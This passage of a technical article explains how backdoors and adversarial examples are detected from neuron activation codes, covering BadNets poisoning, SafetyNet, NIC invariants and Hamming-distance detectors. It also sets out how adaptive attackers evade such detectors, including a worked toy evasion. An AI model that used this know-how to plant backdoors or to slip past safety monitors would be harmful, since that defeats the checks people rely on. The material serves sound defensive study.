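# Detecting adversarial examples and backdoor triggers from neuron activation patterns

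## Activation patterns, adversarial examples and backdoors

A neural network's behaviour comes from numbers fitted to example data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Attackers can make a network give wrong answers in two well-studied ways. They can create an adversarial example by altering an input to the finished network, often so slightly that a person sees no difference. They can also tamper with the training so that the network learns a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes it misbehave whenever a particular pattern appears. In both cases the input may look harmless, and the output is an ordinary answer such as "speed limit sign". Some researchers therefore record the network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce as it processes an input, and try to use them to tell manipulated inputs from normal ones.

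### Neurons, ReLU and activation codes

A network that classifies images receives each picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel if the image is greyscale, and passes the list through a series of layers. A layer is a set of neurons, and a neuron is a small calculation. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number (the bias), and puts the total through a simple non-linear function. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the whole of layer $i$ as

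$$a_i = \phi(w_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $a_{i-1}$ is the output of the layer before, $a_0$ is the input itself, $w_i$ and $b_i$ hold the layer's weights and biases, and $\phi$ is the non-linear function. Training means adjusting the weights and biases until the network's answers match the known labels of many examples as closely as possible. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. The layers in between are "hidden", and the numbers that their neurons output for one input, in one layer or several, make up that input's activation profile.

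A common choice for $\phi$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: $\text{ReLU}(t)=\max(0,t)$. A ReLU neuron fires if its total is positive and outputs zero otherwise. We can therefore simplify the profile drastically, as *CantorNet* (2024) does, by writing 1 for each hidden neuron that fires and 0 for each that does not, then joining the bits into a string called the activation code.

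Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to do by hand. Their toy network has two ReLU neurons. It takes a person's age and income (in thousands of dollars) and returns a loan-approval score and a premium:

$$\text{score}=\text{ReLU}(-1.7\,\text{age}+\text{income}+3),\qquad \text{premium}=\text{ReLU}(2\,\text{age}-1.3\,\text{income}+3)$$

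For a 20-year-old earning 30, the two totals are −1 and 4, so only the second neuron fires and the code is 01. At age 25 and income 40, the totals are 0.5 and 1, and the code is 11. At age 30 and income 50, they are 2 and −2, and the code is 10. Along the straight line from the first person to the last, the code changes twice, at ages 23⅓ and 26⅔, where one of the totals passes through zero. While the code stays the same, the network is an affine function, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Wherever the code is 01, for instance, the score is 0 and the premium is 2 × age − 1.3 × income + 3.

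The same holds for ReLU networks of any size. Once the code is fixed, every ReLU multiplies by one or zero, so the layers collapse into a single affine function of the input. A first-layer neuron fires on one side of a flat boundary in input space. With the first layer's bits fixed, each second-layer total is also an affine function of the input, so its sign also divides the space along a flat boundary, and the argument repeats for each later layer. Every hidden neuron thus contributes one linear inequality, and the inputs that share a code are those that satisfy all of these inequalities. They form a convex polyhedron, a flat-sided region that contains the straight line between any two of its points. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) has a proof along these lines. *ReLU Neural Networks, Polyhedral Decompositions, and Persistent Homology* (2023)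 notes that two regions that share a face differ in a single bit.

These pieces are often called "linear regions", though the term is slightly loose. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, point out that neighbouring regions with different codes can have the same affine function, in which case they merge into one linear region, which need not be convex. In networks learning to read handwritten digits, they found that the number of codes in a two-dimensional slice of the input space was roughly half the square of the number of neurons, and that training changed it little. For 60 neurons, that is about 1,800 of the 2⁶⁰ (about a quintillion) possible codes. This scarcity is specific to such thin slices, and for the full 784-pixel image, their upper bound for so small a network is all 2⁶⁰ codes. With that many codes available, a detector can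 hardly treat every unfamiliar code as suspicious, so it has to measure how far a code is from familiar ones.

A code also omits differences between inputs in the same region. Their activation profiles still vary, and two images with identical codes can be assigned different classes, because the boundary between two classes, where their scores are equal, can run through a region.

### Altered inputs and planted rules

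The name "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible, non-random change to a test image could change a network's prediction arbitrarily. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) defines the term relative to a natural input $x$ that the network assigns to class $l$. A nearby input $x'$ is an adversarial example if the network assigns it to any other class, and a targeted one if the network assigns it to a class $t$ that the attacker chose beforehand. "Nearby" can refer to the number of altered pixels, the straight-line distance between the two images' pixel values, or the largest change to any one pixel. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image that fools one network tends to fool another with a different design or different training data.

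The BadNets paper introduced backdoors to the literature. Its main method was poisoning, which means adding altered samples to the training set. Gu and colleagues took images of US traffic signs, pasted a small yellow square onto some of the stop signs, changed the labels of those images to "speed limit", and trained a sign detector on the mixture. The yellow square is the trigger, the pattern that activates the backdoor. In a language model, the trigger can be a word or a string of characters. The network misread 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained only on clean images, so a buyer who tested it on clean images would have had no reason to suspect a problem. The network also misread a real stop sign near the researchers' office after they stuck a yellow Post-it note on it.

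The crude version of the attack changes the image's label. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the image but keeps its correct label, so someone checking labels by eye finds nothing wrong. An attacker with more access can tamper with the training code or edit the model's weights instead of poisoning the data.

Adversarial and backdoor attacks differ in when the attacker acts and what they change. An adversarial attacker searches the trained network for a weak spot and changes one input, leaving the network as it is. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as "bugs in non-malicious models". A backdoor attacker needs to act twice, first to plant the rule during training and then to show the trigger to the finished network. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes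 backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. In return, the attacker can choose the trigger freely, and it works on any stop sign without further calculation. Universal perturbations are somewhat similar to backdoor triggers, because each is a single small change that causes misclassification when added to most images, but the attacker still has to find them in the network rather than plant them there.

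Even untrained networks can be vulnerable to adversarial examples, so bad training is not needed to explain them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves this for convolutional networks, the standard design for images, with random weights. With high probability, one step in the direction that changes the output fastest is enough to flip the answer. The step has a length of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, where $\|x\|$ is the length of the input as a vector and $d$ is the number of input values. The square root already appears in a single neuron. If $w$ is a random direction of length 1, the sum $w\cdot x$ is typically about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, because the length of $x$ is spread over $d$ directions, and moving $x$ by about that much along $w$ is enough to reverse the sign of the sum. For a 784-pixel digit $\sqrt{d}$ is 28, so, leaving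 constants aside, a change of a few per cent suffices. The theorem covers smooth activation functions but not ReLU, although earlier proofs cover ReLU networks without convolutions.

### Reasons to expect a signature

A signature is a regularity in activations that separates manipulated inputs from normal ones. A backdoor should produce one, because a network that responds to a trigger must contain neurons that detect it. Gu and colleagues averaged the activations in the last convolutional layer of a backdoored sign detector, separately over clean and triggered images. Three groups of neurons were active if and only if the trigger was present, and the trigger did not affect the others.

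Poisoned training samples may also have different activation profiles from clean samples with the same label. For example, a model trained on stop signs with a yellow square and the label "speed limit" classifies them by the square, but it classifies real speed-limit signs by their own appearance. Methods that clean training data rely on some such difference between poisoned and clean samples. Vassilev and colleagues add that these methods work better when the attacker has poisoned a relatively large part of the data than against stealthy attacks.

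The case for adversarial examples is more circumstantial, since researchers still disagree about why they exist. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) proposed a linear explanation. In an affine function with weights $w_i$, shifting every pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by $\varepsilon\sum|w_i|$, which can be large when there are thousands of pixels. If this explanation were complete, an image and its adversarial version could lie in the same linear region and have the same activation code, so the code would not reveal the attack. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this with an algorithm that finds exactly where a line crosses from one of a network's linear regions to the next. On several networks, the image and its adversarial version lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a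 path in a random direction did.

That is encouraging for detecting attacks from the code, but it does not provide a signature of an attack. A detector receives only the altered image, not the original, and the codes of two ordinary photographs usually differ in many bits too. Detection therefore requires the altered image to produce a code or profile that is unusual for images of the predicted class.

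A newer explanation gives some reason to hope for that. Networks appear to store more concepts than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built small synthetic networks in which they controlled the overlap. They found that overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable, because changing one feature also affects others. The attacks that a standard search procedure found matched those predicted from the geometry. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that attacks work by slightly changing many features whose only connection to the target is the overlap. If so, an adversarial image of a panda would activate a mix of features that real pandas do not activate together. This is a plausible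 inference rather than a measured result. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) found that training a network on adversarial examples makes it drop the features that overlap most, but still described the origin of adversarial examples as an open question.

### Three detection tasks and two measures

People who run a neural network can search the training set for poisoned samples, audit the finished model for a backdoor before using it, or check each input at run time before acting on the network's answer. All three checks can apply to backdoors, but only the run-time check applies to adversarial examples, because they leave the training data and the model unchanged.

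The tasks differ in what the defender has to work with. A run-time detector receives one input at a time and must classify it quickly, usually by comparing it with a trusted set of clean inputs. Someone cleaning a training set has every sample and label and no deadline, but no guarantee that any part of the set is clean. An auditor has the model and perhaps some clean data, but does not know whether there is a trigger or what it looks like. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, found that nearly 60% of them are applied only after training, when any attack on the training has already succeeded.

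Most detectors reduce an activation profile to a single suspicion score and flag everything above a threshold. The detection rate is the share of manipulated items that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of normal items that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both. Carlini and Wagner tested two detectors on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and found that catching 70% of adversarial images meant a false positive rate of 40%. If one input in a thousand were adversarial, such a detector would catch 700 of the 1,000 attacks in a million inputs and raise 399,600 false alarms. When attacks are this rare, even a false positive rate of 1% produces about ten false alarms for every attack.

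The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a detector's performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a random manipulated input scores higher than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The result of 70% detection at a 40% false positive rate, taken alone, gives an AUROC of 0.65 if straight lines connect that point to the two extremes of flagging nothing and flagging everything. A detector with a high AUROC can still fail at low false positive rates. If 5% of normal inputs score above every manipulated one and the other 95% score below all of them, the AUROC is 0.95, but the detector catches nothing at a false positive rate of 1%.

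### Attackers who know about the detector

All of these measures depend on which manipulated inputs the tester uses. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the detector. Let $C(x')$ be the class that the network assigns to the altered input $x'$, $t$ the class that the attacker wants, $D(x')$ the detector's score and $\tau$ its threshold. The attacker then has to solve

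$$\min_{x'}\ \|x'-x\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x')=t\ \text{ and }\ D(x')<\tau$$

An adaptive attacker tries to change the input as little as possible while causing a wrong answer and keeping the detector's score below the alarm threshold. An ordinary adversarial attack omits the last condition. Good results against ordinary attacks therefore show only that the inputs those attacks find happen to score high. To stop an adaptive attacker, the detector must ensure that no small change both causes a wrong answer and avoids detection, or make such a change too hard to find.

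In practice attackers replace the conditions with penalties. Carlini and Wagner's attack without a detector minimises $\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot\ell(x')$, where $\ell(x')$ measures by how much the highest-scoring other class still outscores the target. The attack uses gradient descent, repeatedly computing how each pixel affects the total and shifting all the pixels a little in the direction that lowers it. Attackers try several values of the constant $c$, because too small a value leaves the image close to the original with its old label, and too large a value changes the image more than necessary. To evade a detector, they add another penalty, which is high while $D(x')$ is above the threshold. Carlini and Wagner warn that the obvious choice of penalty often makes a detector look much stronger than it is.

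Attacks that follow a gradient are harder to use against activation codes, because a tiny change to a pixel usually flips no bits and so gives no direction to follow. This offers only limited protection, however. Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers have used approximate gradients to beat several defences that hide their true gradients.

A backdoor attacker controls more than an attacker who crafts adversarial examples, and can choose the trigger, the poisoned samples and sometimes the entire training procedure. As with adversarial examples, triggered inputs must produce the chosen answer and score below $\tau$. The model must also remain accurate enough on clean data for the victim to accept it.

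How well an attacker can solve these problems depends on what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the weights, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, and a gray-box attacker is anywhere in between. Adversarial examples transfer between models, so an attacker with limited knowledge can still train a substitute network and detector, use full knowledge of them to craft attacks, and try the results on the real system. Carlini and Wagner classify attackers by whether they are unaware of the detector, know its design but not its parameters, or know everything about it.

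The same terms apply to defenders. Reading activations requires access to the inside of the network, so customers who reach a model only through a company's interface can't do it. In the review by Abad and colleagues, researchers considered an adaptive attacker, the harder test, for about 58% of their own defences. The share was roughly 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences.

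## Reading adversarial images from on/off neuron codes

The simplest way to look for a signature of adversarial images is to record only which neurons fire, not how strongly. Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017) built an early detector, SafetyNet, on this principle. They hypothesized that adversarial images produce patterns in a network's late ReLU layers that natural images do not. SafetyNet compares each new image's on/off code with stored codes of natural and adversarial images, and rejects the image if its code resembles the adversarial ones more.

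### How SafetyNet compares codes

SafetyNet leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a detector that reads one of its late layers. The first step is to quantize the activations, which means replacing each number with one of a few levels. A single threshold turns each neuron's output into one bit. Three thresholds give four levels, which preserve some information about how strongly the neuron fired. Lu and colleagues then train a support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for separating two groups, on codes from natural and adversarial images. It computes

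$$f(c)=\sum_i \alpha_i y_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|c-c_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)+b$$

where $c$ is the new code, the $c_i$ are stored codes, $y_i$ is +1 or −1 depending on which group $c_i$ came from, and training sets the numbers $\alpha_i$ and $b$. The sign of $f(c)$ is the verdict. The exponential, a radial basis function (RBF), is close to 1 when the new code is near $c_i$ and close to 0 when it is far away. The width $\sigma$ determines what counts as near.

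For binary codes, $\|c-c_i\|^2$ is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which the two codes differ, because each differing bit adds 1 to the sum of squares. In the loan-approval example, the code changed from 01 to 11 to 10, so the codes of the first and last applicants are at Hamming distance 2. With $\sigma=1$, the exponential is about 0.37 for a stored code at distance 2 and about 0.00005 for one at distance 20.

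Lu and colleagues expected evasion to be hard because an attacker would have almost no gradient to follow. Binary codes provide little gradient, and when $\sigma$ is small, even flipping a bit hardly changes $f$ unless the code is already close to a stored one. The attacker must therefore do a discrete search for a suitable combination of bits.

They also sketched an argument that copying the code of a harmless image is intractable. A few ReLUs can combine into a bump, a function that is positive only within a narrow range of inputs. A neuron that adds two bumps can fire in two separate ranges, so the inputs that produce a given bit can form disconnected regions. A gradient search that starts in one region may never reach the other.

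This argument doesn't fully support its conclusion. Disconnected pieces remove the guarantees that come with convex problems, but ordinary adversarial attacks on deep networks aren't convex either, and gradient descent routinely solves them. The attacker also doesn't need to copy one particular code, since any code the detector accepts will do. A bit has no useful gradient, but it depends only on whether the total inside the neuron exceeds the threshold. That total does have a useful gradient, so an attacker with access to the network can push it up or down directly.

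### SafetyNet's tests

Lu and colleagues tested SafetyNet on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Against ordinary attacks of the kind in its training data, it did about as well as an earlier detector that passed the unquantized activations to a small neural network. It did better than that detector on kinds of attack missing from the training data. Lu and colleagues think this is because quantization removes subtle details that would interfere with detection.

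The hardest ordinary attack to detect was DeepFool, which repeatedly moves the image towards the nearest class boundary and stops as soon as the class changes. Images that have barely crossed a boundary have less abnormal codes, but the classifier is also less confident about them. Lu and colleagues therefore added a confidence rule, which rejects an image if the second most likely class scores more than a quarter of the top class's score for CIFAR-10, or more than half for ImageNet. On its own, the rule also rejected 7% of normal CIFAR-10 images and 11% of normal ImageNet images.

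They then tried adaptive attacks. They replaced the sharp thresholds with smooth curves and increased $\sigma$ to get a usable gradient. The table gives the share of attack images that the classifier got wrong and the detector missed.

| Adaptive attack | CIFAR-10, codes only | CIFAR-10, with confidence rule | ImageNet, codes only | ImageNet, with confidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels changed | 19.7% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 23.2% |
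| Short straight-line distance | 18.7% | 7.3% | 26.4% | 15.1% |
| Fast gradient sign | 6.9% | 3.4% | 13.0% | 8.3% |
| DeepFool | 22.0% | 8.3% | 45.3% | 2.3% |

These percentages make the detector look better than it is, because many of the attacks failed to change the class. In the straight-line-distance attack on CIFAR-10, 70% of the attack images kept their correct label. Of the 30% that changed class, 63% passed the code check, and a quarter passed both the code check and the confidence rule. Gradient attacks on undefended networks rarely fail this often, so the search was probably weak. A stronger attack in *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) fooled a re-implementation of SafetyNet's classifier and passed both checks on 98 of 100 handwritten digits.

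### A vote among the neurons of ResNet-50

SafetyNet compares whole codes from one layer. In *Dual Graphs of Polyhedral Decompositions for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Jamil, King and colleagues (2022) instead looked for individual neurons that respond differently to adversarial images. They recorded one bit for every neuron in the 17 ReLU layers of ResNet-50, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet. The first four layers have 802,816 neurons each and the last three have 100,352 each, and the full code for each image is about 6.3 million bits long.

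They used the Hamming distance between two regions' codes as a substitute for the smallest number of boundaries a path between the regions must cross, which is impractical to find in so large a network. Neighbouring regions differ in one bit, so every path crosses at least as many boundaries as the Hamming distance, though even the shortest may cross more. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) adds that flipping one bit changes the matrix of the network's affine function by a rank-one matrix, which can alter the output along only one direction. Codes a few bits apart therefore correspond to affine functions that differ in only a few directions, even if the images are far apart.

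The plain Hamming distance counts every bit equally, but many bits are useless for detection. For example, more than 15% of the neurons in the third layer fired for every original image, and more than 10% of those in the first layer fired for none. These neurons behaved the same way on adversarial images, so Jamil and colleagues needed to select which bits to use.

They took 50,000 ImageNet photographs and made an adversarial version of each with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel value by the same small amount, here 0.01, in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. A separate experiment used DAmageNet, a published set of 50,000 adversarial images made from the same photographs by diverting the network's attention from the important part of the image. In each experiment, they used 40,000 images of each kind to select neurons, 5,000 to choose a threshold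 and 5,000 for the final test.

For neuron $k$, let $P_k$ be the share of original images that make it fire, and $\hat P_k$ the share of adversarial images that do. Given a threshold $\lambda$, the detector keeps the neuron if

$$P_k\ge\lambda\ \text{ and }\ 1-\hat P_k\ge\lambda,\qquad\text{or}\qquad 1-P_k\ge\lambda\ \text{ and }\ \hat P_k\ge\lambda$$

In the first case, the neuron fires mostly for original images, so its expected bit for an original is 1. In the second case, it fires mostly for adversarial images, so its expected bit for an original is 0. The detector classifies a new image as original if at least half of the selected neurons have their expected bits, and as adversarial otherwise.

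No neuron fired for every image of one kind and none of the other, as a perfect discriminating neuron would. For FGSM, the largest difference between $P_k$ and $\hat P_k$ was about 0.6, the difference for a neuron that fires for, say, 80% of original images and 20% of adversarial ones. At $\lambda=0.77$, only five neurons qualified as discriminating, two in the ninth layer and three in the tenth, and at $\lambda=0.78$ none did.

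Those five bits still classified 83% of the validation images correctly. A majority vote of five independent bits, each correct 77% of the time, would be correct about 92% of the time. The five neurons must therefore often misclassify the same images.

Lowering the threshold adds many weaker neurons, whose votes improve accuracy. It peaked at 91.14% with $\lambda=0.51$, where a neuron qualifies if it fires for 51% of the originals and 49% of the adversarial images. Jamil and colleagues preferred 0.54, which gave 90.98% with far fewer neurons, and 89.84% on the test images. For DAmageNet, individual neurons were less informative, with differences of at most about 0.4, but a vote with $\lambda=0.61$ reached 90.81% on the test images.

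The detector's accuracy was 90%, but its errors were split unevenly. On the FGSM validation images, the detector with $\lambda=0.54$ caught 96% of the adversarial images but also flagged 14% of the originals. If one input in a thousand were adversarial, it would raise about 147 false alarms for every attack it caught.

### Similarity graphs and a linear classifier

A year later, Jamil, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Hamming Similarity and Graph Laplacians for Class Partitioning and Adversarial Image Detection*, went back to comparing codes as a whole. They first asked whether the codes in each layer of ResNet-50 can separate two classes of ordinary images, such as tench (a fish) and thunder snakes. From each layer, they kept the 1,000 bits most strongly associated with the two classes in the training images. They defined the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ as $A_{ij}=1-H_{ij}$, where $H_{ij}$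 is the share of the selected bits that differ between the two images.

These similarities form a graph with a node for each image and a weight on each connection. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the row sums of $A$, the graph Laplacian is $L=D-A$. Its second-smallest eigenvalue has an eigenvector, the Fiedler vector, that contains one number $v_i$ for each image. Among vectors of length 1 whose entries add up to zero, this vector makes

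$$v^\top L v=\sum_{i<j}A_{ij}(v_i-v_j)^2$$

as small as possible. Similar images therefore receive similar numbers, and the method splits the images into those with negative and those with positive numbers.

For tench and thunder snakes, this split matched the true classes for 60% of the test images in the first layer and 52% in the fourth (chance is 50%). The match then rose unevenly, reaching 100% in layers 15 and 16 and 99% in layer 17, so the late codes contain a lot of information about what is in an image.

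Jamil and colleagues detected attacks with a different method, a linear SVM, which adds up weighted bits and compares the sum with a threshold. Its input was 1,000 or 2,048 of the 100,352 bits in the last ReLU layer. The four attacks were FGSM, DAmageNet, projected gradient descent (which takes many small FGSM-like steps), and Carlini and Wagner's attack. On images from 100 randomly chosen classes, 2,048 bits gave an accuracy of 97% to 99% on each attack. With all four attacks pooled, the accuracy was 97.9% and the AUROC was 0.996. An SVM using 2,048 real-valued activations from the penultimate layer scored 94.2% and 0.97. Across three sets of images, the bits gave higher accuracy in 13 of 15 comparisons, and both exceptions involved Carlini and Wagner's attack.

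These scores should be treated with caution because, according to the published procedure, Jamil and colleagues selected the bits separately for original and adversarial images before combining the two groups to train the SVM. If the two selections differed, the same column of the SVM's input would represent one neuron in the originals and another in the adversarial images, and the SVM could use that mismatch to tell the groups apart. This would not work in practice, because choosing which bits to read from a new image would require already knowing whether it was adversarial. The real-valued activations needed no selection, so the comparison may also unfairly favour the bits. Repeating the experiment with one common set of bits would show whether the separate selection affected the results.

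### Evading a one-bit detector by hand

A toy network with two inputs shows how a detector can catch the smallest attack but miss a slightly larger one. The network assigns an input $(x_1,x_2)$ to class A if $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$, and to class B otherwise. The detector monitors one neuron, $\text{ReLU}(x_2-0.92)$, and raises an alarm if it fires. The original input, $(1.0,\,0.9)$, belongs to class A and does not make the neuron fire.

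An attacker who doesn't know about the detector takes the shortest route to the class boundary. That route leads to $(0.95,\,0.95)$, at a distance of

$$\sqrt{0.05^2+0.05^2}\approx0.071$$

The class changes to B, but $x_2$ is now above 0.92, so the neuron fires and the detector catches the attack. An adaptive attacker raises $x_2$ only to 0.92 and lowers $x_1$ further, ending at $(0.92,\,0.92)$. The distance is

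$$\sqrt{0.08^2+0.02^2}\approx0.082$$

The class is again B, but the neuron stays off. A change 17% larger than the minimum evades the detector, although a test with minimum-size attacks on this input would have given it a perfect detection rate.

Monitoring more neurons can close this gap. Suppose a second neuron fires when $x_1$ exceeds 0.95, and the detector also raises an alarm when this neuron is silent. Any input that passes must have $x_1$ above 0.95 and $x_2$ at or below 0.92, so it belongs to class A and evasion is impossible. However, the detector also rejects every legitimate input of class B. A useful detector has to accept some codes from every class, and the attacker can aim for those codes.

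### Information missing from the bits

Each bit records only whether a neuron fires, not how strongly, so an attacker can change the activations considerably without changing the code, as long as no neuron crosses its threshold. Some monitors also check values, such as those in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) that record the range of each neuron's output.

Losing this information affects ordinary classification surprisingly little. In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers and recorded only the sign of each neuron's total. For a ReLU network, this is the activation code with −1 in place of 0. They then classified each test image by a vote among the training images with the nearest codes in the last hidden layer. In sufficiently wide and deep networks, the vote's accuracy was within three percentage points of the full network's.

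They also altered signs and magnitudes separately. Flipping a random 20% of the signs reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level of guessing. When they replaced every magnitude with a random number but kept the original signs, ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, still classified 93–95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A ReLU network without ResNet's shortcut connections lost about 36 percentage points of accuracy.

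If the predicted class depends mainly on the on/off code, an attack that changes the class will usually have to change many bits, and a detector can look for those changes. But the attack may also make the code resemble the normal codes of the wrong class. An image of a panda whose code closely matches the codes of real gibbon images would be hard to flag from its code alone.

Göring and colleagues attribute the dominance of signs to averaging. In a layer of $d$ neurons, the signs' contribution to the gap between two class scores grows in proportion to $d$, while random deviations in the magnitudes partly cancel, so their contribution grows only as about $\sqrt d$. This argument applies to typical inputs, but an attacker can choose atypical ones. If many magnitudes change slightly in directions that all favour the wrong class, their effects also add up in proportion to $d$. So even though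 signs dominate on normal images, some changes of class may not be visible in the code.

### Attacks or merely unusual images?

Neither of the two studies by Jamil and colleagues tested a detector on an adaptive attack or on an attack missing from its training data. In 2022 they built one detector from examples of FGSM and another from examples of DAmageNet, and did not try either on the other attack. In 2023 they trained the pooled SVM on all the attacks in its test. The five-bit detector looks especially vulnerable to an adaptive attack, since an attacker who knows which neurons it uses needs only three of them to have their expected bits.

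It is also unclear whether the selected bits respond only to attacks or to any unusual input. Jamil and colleagues listed this as an open question in 2022, and other work gives reason to suspect that the bits respond to anything unusual. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor built without any attack examples. For each class, the monitor stores the codes of correctly classified training images. It warns if a new image's code differs from every stored code of the predicted class by more than a set number of bits.

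On handwritten digits, with a tolerance of two bits, the monitor flagged 0.6% of normal validation images. The network had misclassified 31.66% of the flagged images, compared with 1.19% of all images. Unusual codes were therefore associated with errors even without an attack, though the monitor caught only about one error in six. On stop signs, with a tolerance of three bits, it flagged 4.58% of images, and the network had misclassified more than half of them.

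*Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns* (Olber, Radlak and colleagues, 2022) used the smallest Hamming distance between an image's code and any training code to detect images unlike the network's training data. The method needed no adversarial images, so a large distance is not specific to attacks.

SafetyNet showed the same lack of specificity in its creators' own tests. Lu and colleagues trained a version to protect a classifier that predicts whether a photograph and its depth map, which records the distance to each point, show a real scene. The two detectors, each on a different layer, flagged 10–12% of genuine pairs, about 80% of pairs saved as low-quality JPEGs, and 45–52% of pairs from a computer-animated film. The formula for $f(c)$ helps explain these results. When a code is far from every stored one, all the exponentials are close to zero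 and $f(c)$ is close to $b$, so the detector classifies the code the same way whether an attack or heavy compression made it unfamiliar.

Rejecting unfamiliar images can be useful because a classifier is less reliable on them. It becomes a problem when the operator treats every alarm as evidence of an attack, or when the classifier routinely receives blurred and compressed images. Comparing adversarial images with harmless ones that carry the same amount of random noise would help show whether the selected neurons detect attacks specifically. If they responded equally to both, they would be detecting disturbance in general.

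## Checking that each layer follows normally from the last: the NIC detector

An attacked image can produce on/off codes in two consecutive layers that are each ordinary but never normally occur together. A detector that reads one layer at a time would miss this. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2019) therefore built Neural-network Invariant Checking (NIC), a detector that also checks whether each layer follows normally from the one before.

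The NIC paper explains the idea with a toy network that has two classes, A and B. The first hidden layer contains neurons 1 to 5, and the second contains neurons 6 to 8.

| Input | Neurons firing in layer 1 | Neurons firing in layer 2 | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal A | 1, 2, 3 | 6, 7 | A |
| Normal B | 2, 3, 4 | 7, 8 | B |
| First attack | 1, 2, 3 | 7, 8 | B |
| Second attack | 2, 3, 4 | 7, 8, at unusual strengths | A |

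In the first attack, layer 1 looks like a normal A and layer 2 looks like a normal B, so only the step between them is abnormal. In the second, the same neurons fire as for a normal B, and the network outputs A only because of how strongly they fire. Ma and colleagues call the relation between the neurons that fire in consecutive layers "provenance", and argue that attacks work by disturbing the provenance, the activation values, or both. NIC learns what is normal for each, in the form of provenance invariants and value invariants.

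NIC borrows the idea of an invariant from software security, where it means a condition that must hold whenever a program reaches a certain point. In the NIC paper's example, a program that computes Fibonacci numbers has two checks. The first stops the program if the input is negative, which catches corrupted data. The second stops it if the function was called from anywhere other than the two lines that are supposed to call it. This check, called control-flow integrity, catches attackers who divert a program from its proper path. A ReLU network can also be written as a program, a loop that computes each neuron's total and then branches, setting the output to zero if the total is negative. An input can therefore change the branches taken by changing which neurons fire, or corrupt the data by changing how strongly they fire.

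A programmer can list the legitimate callers of a function exactly, but nobody can do this for the activations of a neural network. NIC has to estimate the legitimate activations from examples, so it will sometimes reject normal inputs and accept attacks.

### Building the invariants

Learning provenance directly, by recording two neighbouring layers together and modelling which combinations are normal, is impractical for large layers. One network in the study had a layer of 802,816 neurons, so a pair of layers could produce 1.6 million numbers per image, and data with so many dimensions are too sparse for a model to learn much from.

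NIC instead reduces each layer to a prediction. For every layer $l$ it keeps the original network up to that layer, freezes the weights, and attaches a new softmax layer, which turns one score per class into probabilities that add up to 1. The result is a "derived model":

$$D_l(x)=\text{softmax}(V_l\,a_l+c_l)$$

Here $a_l$ is the output of layer $l$ for the input $x$, and $V_l$ and $c_l$ are the new layer's weights and biases. Only these weights and biases need training, which is quick. The provenance of layers $l$ and $l+1$ is the pair $(D_l(x),\,D_{l+1}(x))$, which contains 20 numbers for a ten-class problem and 2,000 for ImageNet.

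Suppose a network distinguishes birds, bats and dogs. An early layer responds to body features, and its derived model connects beaks, feathers and claws with birds; wings, teeth and fur with bats; and teeth, fur, claws and tails with dogs. The next layer responds to "four legs", which its derived model connects with dogs, and "two wings", which it connects with both birds and bats. For normal images, the two predictions might be bat then bat, dog then dog, or bat then bird, since the second layer confuses birds and bats. Dog then bird would be very unusual, so NIC would treat it as a violation.

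With this simplification, NIC tracks how the evidence for each class changes from layer to layer, instead of which neurons activate which. Ma and colleagues call this an approximate notion of provenance. NIC also compares only neighbouring layers, so an attack on a deep network could in principle shift the evidence a little at each layer while keeping every pair within the normal range.

SafetyNet needs adversarial images for its training. NIC uses one-class classification, which means learning the boundary of a group from members of that group alone. It trains only on normal inputs, so the defender does not have to guess which attacks to prepare for. The method is a one-class support vector machine, which in its standard form uses the same exponential measure of similarity as SafetyNet:

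$$h(z)=\sum_i \alpha_i \exp(-\gamma\|z-z_i\|^2)-\rho$$

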